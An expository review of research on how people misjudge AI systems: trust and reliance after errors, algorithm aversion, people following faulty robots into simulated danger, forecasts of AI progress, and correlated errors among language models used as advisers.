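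Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), users lost more trust when an unhelpful answer was less like what a person might have said, even though the answers were equally uninformative. For example, a parent who asks about a toddler's sleep might lose less trust after a useless answer about naps than after one about shoes.

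Projection could also lead people to give AI the wrong tasks. *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (Raux, 2024) is the plan for a further experiment in which participants choose about 60 times whether to delegate a mathematical task to a human or an AI, and immediately learn whether their choice succeeded. The theory predicts that people will use AI for tasks on which it may do relatively worse than humans. For example, they might give the AI only easy tasks and so never discover that its advantage is on hard ones.

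### Does it matter which tasks the AI fails?

If people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, and easy ones easy, they should be more reluctant to use an AI after it fails at something simple. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with 577 US adults. Participants first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five, which were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The rules made it in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

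The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance:

| Hypothesis | Did it hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More errors reduce use | Yes | Average bids of $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21 after one, three and five errors |
| Errors on easy tasks reduce use more than errors on hard tasks | No | $0.23 after easy-task errors, $0.25 after hard-task errors |
| Difficulty matters more when there are several errors | No | No significant difference |
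| Three easy-task errors reduce use at least as much as five hard-task errors, give or take $0.05 | Yes | Difference significantly below the $0.05 margin |
| One easy-task error reduces use at least as much as three hard-task errors, give or take $0.05 | No | Difference not significantly below the margin |

The fourth hypothesis would have been true even if difficulty made no difference, so it is not evidence that errors on easy tasks do more damage. Two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents, well within the five-cent margin.

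The bids also changed less than they should have. If the tool's record carried over to the new diagrams, the chance to use it was worth $0.45 after one error, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. Participants may have expected the tool to succeed less often than in the demonstration because they had to write their own instructions for it. But even if they expected 60% of its earlier success rate, their bids should have fallen from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after three and $0.15 after five. Their actual bids fell by about half as much.

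Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind strange errors if the pattern is easy to see. Calculators are very unlike people, but everyone knows what calculators can and can't do. In this experiment, the diagrams appeared in order of complexity, so it was fairly easy to notice that the tool failed on the simple ones. Chatbot users seldom see failures in such a clear order. The averages may also hide some learning, since a person who noticed the pattern would bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. The result therefore doesn't refute Dreyfuss and Raux, whose experiments measured beliefs as well as use.

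### Learning from a track record

People might not need to understand an AI's abilities if they could learn from experience how often to believe it. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, broken down by the adviser's earlier record.

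| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback after each answer | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about. Participants relied less on an assistant that had repeatedly misled them when they learned the right answer after each conversation, although 61% still followed it after four straight errors. The assistant's record didn't affect how much they relied on it when they didn't learn the answers.

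In the third experiment, a harder test, the last question was the one on which the participant was most confidently right, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, people followed the previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed them 38% and 48% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

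All four figures from the third experiment are rates of following bad advice, so the 67% is partly a result of participants having learned to trust a good adviser. They had a decent reason to switch, because the feedback had shown that the assistant was right each time it had disagreed with them before. People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right in these experiments, as 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

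People without feedback noticed some errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, an assistant that disagreed with them persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But those who had resisted its false claims were no less willing to follow it later. They seem to have rejected particular answers without concluding that the assistant was unreliable. Even with feedback, people who noticed that an assistant was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

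Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint stating the supposed answer. With feedback, they followed hints from a reliable source 25% of the time and hints from an unreliable source 6% of the time. Conversation made the AI more persuasive overall but did not clearly change how much people learned from its record.

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with other participants who had the same instructions to persuade. People ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In the last conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, they followed the AI about 71% of the time and the human about 48%.

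This does not show that people trust a machine more because it is a machine. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was an AI or a human. Nearly all of those with an AI recognised it, but those with a human guessed no better than chance, and their guesses had no clear effect on whether they switched. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics far more often. The human advisers had to defend answers they may not have understood, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they were arguing for the truth. In daily life, people asking for help would look for someone who knew the subject.

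The AI also benefited more from a good record than the humans did, but it started from a high level. When it disagreed with people in the first conversation, they switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin by trusting AI and lose trust when they see evidence against it. Self-rated expertise did not help participants resist, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted somewhat better, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments. No one earned money for being right, and the AI had instructions to persuade, so the exact rates probably don't apply to everyday use.

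### Which tasks reveal the answer

People can learn from an AI's record only if they find out whether its advice was right, preferably soon. A programmer who runs a piece of code sees immediately if it crashes. A driver finds out whether the suggested road is clear, and a shop manager can compare a sales forecast with the week's actual sales. But these outcomes may show only part of what matters, since code can run without crashing and still expose a password.

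Users learn less about where an AI is wrong from many requests for advice. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear. The outcomes of job applications and business decisions depend on many other things, so a failure may not be the AI's fault. Questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend may never have a settled answer.

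Even clear outcomes accumulate slowly. If an AI is wrong with probability *e* and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets *n* answers right in a row is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

An AI that is wrong 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly, so a perfect record of that length doesn't rule out an error rate that high. A person's success on hard questions is also evidence that they can answer easy ones. If an AI's success on one kind of question doesn't predict its success on another, the user needs a separate record for each kind, and a new version of the model may make the old records useless.

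Users also tend to count undiscovered errors as successes. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 15 of them wrong, and the user finds out about only five. The user will think the AI is right 95% of the time when it is right 85% of the time. This kind of experience can make people more confident without making them better at judging the AI.

### Rejecting an algorithm after it errs

When people do see a machine's mistakes, they can react too strongly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants act as business school admissions officers and predict how well real students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same application data. Each participant first saw the results of the model's predictions, of their own, of both or of neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their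 pay.

In one of the five studies, the model's forecasts were off by 22 percentile points on average and the participants' by 27. Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same pattern appeared when people chose between the model and another person, and in a task about airline passengers where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

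Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because an average miss of 22 points is disappointing in a model that the researchers had described as sophisticated. But it was a mistake to switch to a forecaster with even larger misses. People consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, but mostly did not lose confidence in a human after seeing the human err. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who shrugs off choosing a bad route but stops using a GPS that makes the same mistake.

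As Logg and colleagues point out, this work is about what people do after they see an algorithm err, though other writers often cite it as a measure of how much people use algorithms in general. Its findings are therefore compatible with algorithm appreciation. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. This suggests that people had objected partly to having no control over the model's errors.

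### Following a robot into a fire

An experiment led by the University of California, Merced, seems to show the opposite reaction. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) reports that nearly three in five participants followed a robot into simulated danger even though they had watched it get lost and admit its mistakes. About 300 students took part in the virtual-reality study, according to the Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026). The researchers copied a real laboratory in detail and added the smell of smoke and warm air from a heater.

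A robot guided each student through a building and took two wrong turns. When a fire or a shooting then began, the robot told the student to follow it, and 59% did, walking past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunfire. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for one that did not look human. When the robot lost power and stopped giving directions, every student went to safety or hid, so they evidently took the danger seriously and could find a safe place without help.

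Earlier studies found similar behaviour. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes a mock fire in a real building, where people followed an emergency robot that had already proved unreliable, some even after hearing that it had broken down. UC Merced describes another experiment in which over half of the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

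### When people forgive a machine's errors

The two groups of studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues measured how much people's use of a model fell after they saw it err. The robot study measured how many people still followed the robot after it had erred, which was 59%. 홍 gives no figure for a robot that made no mistakes, so far more people might have followed that one. Jones's first experiment found both effects. Four errors cut reliance sharply, from 95% to 61%, but that was still far too high for an assistant that had never been right.

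Whether a reaction is a mistake also depends on the alternative. The business-school model was inaccurate but better than the participants, so they should have kept using it. The robot was leading people past exits they could have used. In both cases, people would have chosen better if they had compared the machine with the best available alternative instead of with their expectations of it.

Whether people accept advice seems to depend a good deal on how confident they are in their own answer. In Jones's experiments, people who were surer of their original answer were harder to sway. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were less likely to choose the model when an easier accuracy target made them more confident in their own forecasts. Someone in a burning building may doubt their own judgment even if they passed an exit a minute ago.

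The way people receive advice probably matters too. Dietvorst's participants had time to choose between two sets of forecasts, and saw no arguments for the model's. People in a conversation hear reasons, and people following a robot have to decide whether to leave it. In the third of Jones's experiments, people gave up a correct answer 42% of the time after a conversation with the AI, but only 17% of the time after a bare hint from it.

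The Merced researchers favour stress as the explanation. They argue that it narrows attention and strengthens the urge to stay close to others, so people treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. CBS News reports that in the Georgia Tech research, people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency. Time pressure alone is probably not enough, since a 30-second deadline did not make Shaw and Nave's participants consult a chatbot more often.

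The effect of a human appearance is less clear. More people followed the humanoid robot in the Merced study. But in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) found that people grew more suspicious of a humanoid robot that made errors, especially if it was an expressive conversation partner. People may still obey a system they are suspicious of. In Jones's first experiment, most participants with the always-wrong assistant took its advice in the last conversation, yet as a group they rated it unreliable soon afterwards.

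People may also disregard an error if they think it has little to do with the task at hand. Vafa and colleagues found that most answers didn't change what people expected on other questions, and people may likewise see a robot's wrong turn on an ordinary walk as weak evidence of how it will behave in a fire. But when the robot in the Georgia Tech study made obvious errors during the evacuation, participants began to question it, according to CBS News, although some still followed it.

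## Predicting fast change and many interacting systems

A user who has worked out where an AI system is reliable still has to guess how long that will stay true. Developers often replace a model within months, and the new one may be cheaper, better at some tasks and worse at others. AI systems also increasingly interact, so a user may need to predict how several of them will respond to one another. People were already bad at predicting fast change and the behavior of interacting systems before AI.

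### Growth that compounds

Exponential growth bias is the habit of judging compounding change as if it continued in a straight line. Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first psychological experiment on it in 1975. In a later paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers describe the error with a formula. If a series grows as e^(*bx*), where *x* counts the steps, people continue it roughly as

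*α* · e^(*βbx*)

with *α* close to 1 and *β* typically below 0.2. Suppose a quantity doubles at every step. With *β* at 0.2, people expect it to grow by only 15% per step, so after ten steps they expect it to be four times as large when it will be 1,024 times as large. "Straight line" is therefore a simplification, because people allow for some compounding but far too little. As the paper's title says, showing them more of the series does not help.

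The difficulty seems specific to compounding. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people asked to extend trends in scatterplots extended the linear ones precisely and with little bias. Outside the laboratory, *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that households with more exponential growth bias borrowed more and saved less. AI gives people many new chances to make this error.

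### What a 13-fold fall means

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI, has fallen about 13-fold a year. If that rate continued, a dollar that buys one unit of work today would buy 13 units in one year and 169 in two. Someone who expected the first year's gain of 12 units to repeat, rather than compound, would predict only 25 units after two years.

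Suppose a firm decides against having AI read all its customers' letters because it would cost $1 million a year. After two years the price would be about $5,900, while a manager who thinks linearly would expect $40,000. If the firm must also pay staff $100,000 a year to check the results, the true total is $106,000 and the manager's forecast is $140,000. The bias then matters much less, because most of the remaining cost is staff pay, which doesn't fall at a compounding rate.

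People may also make smaller errors about falling prices than about rising quantities. Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people misjudged decreasing series considerably less than increasing ones. This may be because projecting a decline in a straight line soon gives an absurd answer. If a price fell from $100 to $8 in a year, a straight-line projection would put it well below zero a year later.

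Forecasters who understand compounding can still overestimate change by choosing the wrong rate. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Someone who compounds the early rate expects a 5,625-fold fall over the two years, but if the rate slows gradually, the actual fall is about 350-fold. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.23-fold on another, which compound to about 600-fold and 10-fold over two years.

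### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results so far. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. For the gold-medal result that AI systems achieved at the Olympiad in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

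Unlikely things sometimes happen, and one general advance in AI could settle all four of these questions, so they aren't independent. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes similar underestimates in forecasting contests from 2021 to 2023. Educated members of the public did much worse than the tournament's participants over the full set of questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and climate technology.

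The largest forecasting errors concern mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result by late October. The experts in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, came closer. They gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040.

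Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, many of whom were early in AI careers and expected rapid progress.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
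| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because some people answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top score from 2% to 24% by the end of 2024. Those people gave much higher forecasts. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast from before the announcement was already too low a year before its deadline.

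Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems that take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this figure to about 75%. At 75%, a development that the scenario placed a year away would take 16 months.

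Well-known figures in AI have made larger forecasting errors. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, of which only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The failed predictions include the claims that radiologists would soon be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five predictions chosen for their prominence are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

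It is too early to check the accuracy of the longest-range forecasts. The median date researchers gave for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey reported in 2018 and 2047 in a 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers had learned from recent progress or were following an old habit of predicting that such AI was 15 to 25 years away.

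### Growth bias or the wrong rate?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth. Todd's account of his own errors partly supports this. He hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

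The revenue forecasts are harder to blame on growth bias. Many forecasters who explained their reasoning multiplied past revenue by two or three, so they expected it to compound. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure, but that figure was out of date. Revenue actually started at about $6.4 billion and grew 4.8-fold. If forecasters worked from the survey's figure, the old number made their forecasts too low by a factor of about 1.4, and underestimating growth lowered them by another factor of 1.4.

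Progress also sped up. After September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 14 points a year. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Both trends are linear, so someone who extended the old one accurately would still have forecast too little progress. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last and often chose a number halfway between the two. That was sensible given the uncertainty, but it turned out to be wrong. The change in pace cannot explain the underestimates from 2021 to 2023.

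The forecasters who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts forecast 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. They were evidently willing to predict rapid growth, but expected it in the wrong technology. Across all the questions, individual participants also failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends. This is a reason to start forecasts from the trend, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which helped the program.

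Extending a trend gives wrong predictions when growth levels off. An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, then flattens as it nears a ceiling. If the odds of success double every year, a benchmark score of 1% rises to about 2% in a year, but a score of 50% rises only to 67%. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which the evaluator METR had interpreted as exponential growth. They found that the curve's steepest point had already passed.

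Later progress gives that conclusion little support. Todd reports that most forecasters on the expert panel thought AI would complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Ge and colleagues mainly wanted to show that such forecasts are fragile, and they seem right about that. Growth bias probably contributed to some of the misses, but choosing the wrong rate seems to have contributed at least as much.

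### Experience with last year's model

People also forecast informally whenever they use their experience with an old model to decide how much to trust a new one. Suppose a paralegal learns that an AI gets 70% of calculations and 95% of legal references right. The next version gets 95% of calculations right but only 85% of references. If the paralegal still does the calculations by hand, with 85% accuracy, this underreliance lowers their accuracy by ten percentage points. The paralegal also expects one reference in 20 to be wrong, but about one in seven now is.

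Sound judgments about AI can quickly become outdated, as forecasting shows. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026, he thought they were close, as he explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of professionals beat a team of bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, a lead too small to be statistically significant. Someone who stopped consulting the bots in 2025 would have been right, but would have had much less reason to avoid them a year later.

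Cues that people have learned can also become less useful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a test in which US adults recognised 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney, an AI image generator, as AI-generated, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025. If half the images were real, guessing would score 50%, so people would have lost most of their earlier advantage over guessing.

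People who follow AI closely have to revise their expectations in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, became more doubtful that AI research would be fully automated before 2028, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. A later post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reported that several new models in a row had exceeded expectations. Ordinary users have less time to keep up. How much accuracy they lose is uncertain, because experiments on trust usually give people the same adviser throughout. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same users through a change of model and measure their reliance separately on tasks where performance improved and tasks where it got worse.

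### How many steps ahead people think

Predicting several interacting AI systems is a different problem, because what each one does depends on what the others do. Economists study this kind of reasoning with a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

Level-*k* theory sorts players by how many steps they think ahead. Level-0 players pick without considering anyone else, so their numbers average about 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and so picks 22. In a large group, a level-*k* player picks

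50 × (2/3)^*k*

With enough steps, the guess approaches 0. If everyone picks 0, nobody can do better by switching, so 0 is the game's equilibrium. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), the economist Rosemarie Nagel found that many first guesses were close to 33 or 22, as if people were thinking one or two steps ahead.

Stopping there can be sensible. If the average guess is 33, the winning number is 22, and a player who reasons all the way to 0 will probably lose. Players need to judge how far the others will think, which is hard when the others are AI systems.

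There is little evidence on how people play this game against language models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes an experiment with real payoffs in which each participant played a three-player version against ChatGPT and Claude. Participants chose lower numbers against the models than against other people, and more of them chose 0. They seem to have expected the models to reason well, but both models picked 50.

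This mistake was probably harmless. If the closest guess wins, as in the usual game, any number below 50 beats two opponents who both pick 50. For example, a person who picks 0 brings the average down to 33.3 and the target to 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. So someone who wrongly thought the models were perfect reasoners would have won, and might have taken the win as proof of that belief. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, models from 2022 and 2023, so it doesn't show how current models play.

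### Many agents at once

A real system may contain far more than three players, and they may act repeatedly. Stewart (2026) estimates in *The Epoch Brief* that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, could soon number nearly 2 billion at the upper end.

Even two simple agents can produce a result that neither owner wants. Suppose one bookshop's agent always prices a rare book 1% below a rival's copy. The rival doesn't have the book and would have to buy it from the first shop to fill an order, so its agent charges 25% more than the first shop. If both agents update their prices once a day, the price rises by about 24% a day, and a $20 book costs about $12,000 after a month. Each rule makes sense alone, so an owner who thinks only one step ahead sees a sensible margin. To notice the problem, the owner has to predict the other agent's reply and then compound the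 result, so shallow strategic reasoning and growth bias can make each other worse.

There seems to be no direct evidence on how well people predict what many AI agents will do to one another. The guessing game is only a rough guide, since its players choose once and at the same time. AI agents may be no harder to predict than human traders, who have also often surprised people. Agents running on the same model might all make the same move, which could make a sudden swing more likely. But an owner can run copies of some agents in a simulation before releasing them, and so discover outcomes like the $12,000 book without having to predict them.

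## Treating agreement among AI systems as independent evidence

Someone who doesn't know how far to trust one AI system can ask several others the same question and see whether they agree. This is a good habit with human advisers. If two strangers separately say that a bridge is closed, it probably is, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Social proof is psychologists' term for the tendency to take other people's agreement as a sign that something is true or sensible. People who rely on it go by how many others agree, but whether that number is good evidence depends on how those others came to agree.

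### What five advisers are worth

Suppose five advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 84%

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that when voters are independent and each is better than chance, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. But if four of five advisers copy the fifth, who is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right only 70% of the time.

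Unanimity is stronger evidence than a bare majority. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, each independent yes multiplies the odds of yes by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Someone who began 50% sure should therefore be 98.6% sure after five yeses. If the five advisers are copies of one another, only one yes counts, and the person should be 70% sure.

Most real advisers fall between these extremes. Suppose the five copy one source on half of the questions and answer the rest independently, and the person asking can't tell when they are copying.

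| | Independent | Copies half the time | Always copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 84% | 77% | 70% |
| All five agree | 17% of questions | 59% | 100% |
| Unanimous answer is right | 98.6% | 74% | 70% |

Copying half the time removes most of the value of unanimity, because most of the unanimous answers then come from copying.

Independent advisers often disagree, even when they are good. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A panel can therefore be very accurate despite frequent disagreement. If its advisers hardly ever disagree, they may share a common source, unless the questions are easy.

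### Averaging estimates

When advisers give numbers, people can average them so that some errors cancel out. If *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With *ρ* at 0.1, five advisers are worth about 3.6 independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.8, they are worth 1.2. Adding more advisers can't raise the effective number above 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.8 even a thousand are worth only 1.25. The formula also assumes that the errors have no common direction. If every adviser overestimates by ten, so does the average.

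### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation. For example, a reader may see the same report in four newspapers and feel much surer of it, although all four took it from one news agency. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites Enke and Zimmermann (2019), among others, as evidence that people make this mistake.

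A person can make this error with a single AI adviser if both have seen the same evidence. Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises them to 3 to 1. An AI that has looked at the same shadow also gives 3 to 1. If the AI has noticed nothing new, the probability of pneumonia is still 75%, but a doctor who multiplies the two results gets odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

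*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes research in which radiologists neglected this overlap and also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make a worker less accurate if the worker counts shared evidence twice, and that trusting the AI too little may partly offset this error. Persuading such a worker to trust the AI more could therefore do harm.

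Correlation neglect is probably harder to avoid with AI advisers than with people. Someone who hears the same rumour from two colleagues can ask where each heard it. Five chatbots have different names and word their answers differently, and a user has little chance of finding out what their training had in common.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. It measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

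Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. A model sold by Google and one sold by Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Wrong answers can match more often than random choice would predict because some are more tempting than others. For example, people who independently miss the bat-and-ball question mostly say 10 cents. The 60% figure therefore shows that agreement between models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were random, but it doesn't show that models are more alike than people are.

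In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared the judgments of nine models from seven companies with those of people. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right on 72% of the questions, almost exactly the score of the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

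When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was wrong 37% of the time when at least one model disagreed. Users would be right to trust a unanimous panel more than a divided one, as long as they didn't treat it as nearly infallible.

By the same measure, panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes in Kohli's three main data sets, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison favours people, because a mistake shared by most of the annotators would count as the correct answer. Ambiguous questions do not fully explain the models' similarity, since the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

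### When a majority loses to one model

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

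Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, but whether it helps depends on what it's compared with. The panel mixed strong and weak models, with an average score of about 75% and a low of 57.7%. The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it was a good choice only for someone who didn't know which model was best.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and describe this as knowledge that the group has but voting fails to recover. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence of such knowledge.

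### Accurate advisers or different ones?

Someone who wants a second opinion might choose a model from a different company, hoping that it will make different mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how much this helps. They measured false agreement, which occurs when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the rate of false agreement is

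*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent models would have. For example, if two models each accept 20% of false claims and *ρ* is 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing *ρ* to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate and leaving *ρ* at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. In this range, making the models more accurate helps much more than making them slightly more diverse.

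Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 models with openly available weights. They trained simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly.

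They also looked at the models' ordinary outputs, after adjusting for a tendency to say yes too often. On three of their data sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. On a set of plain factual statements, the share was below 3%. The strength of agreement as evidence therefore depends heavily on the subject.

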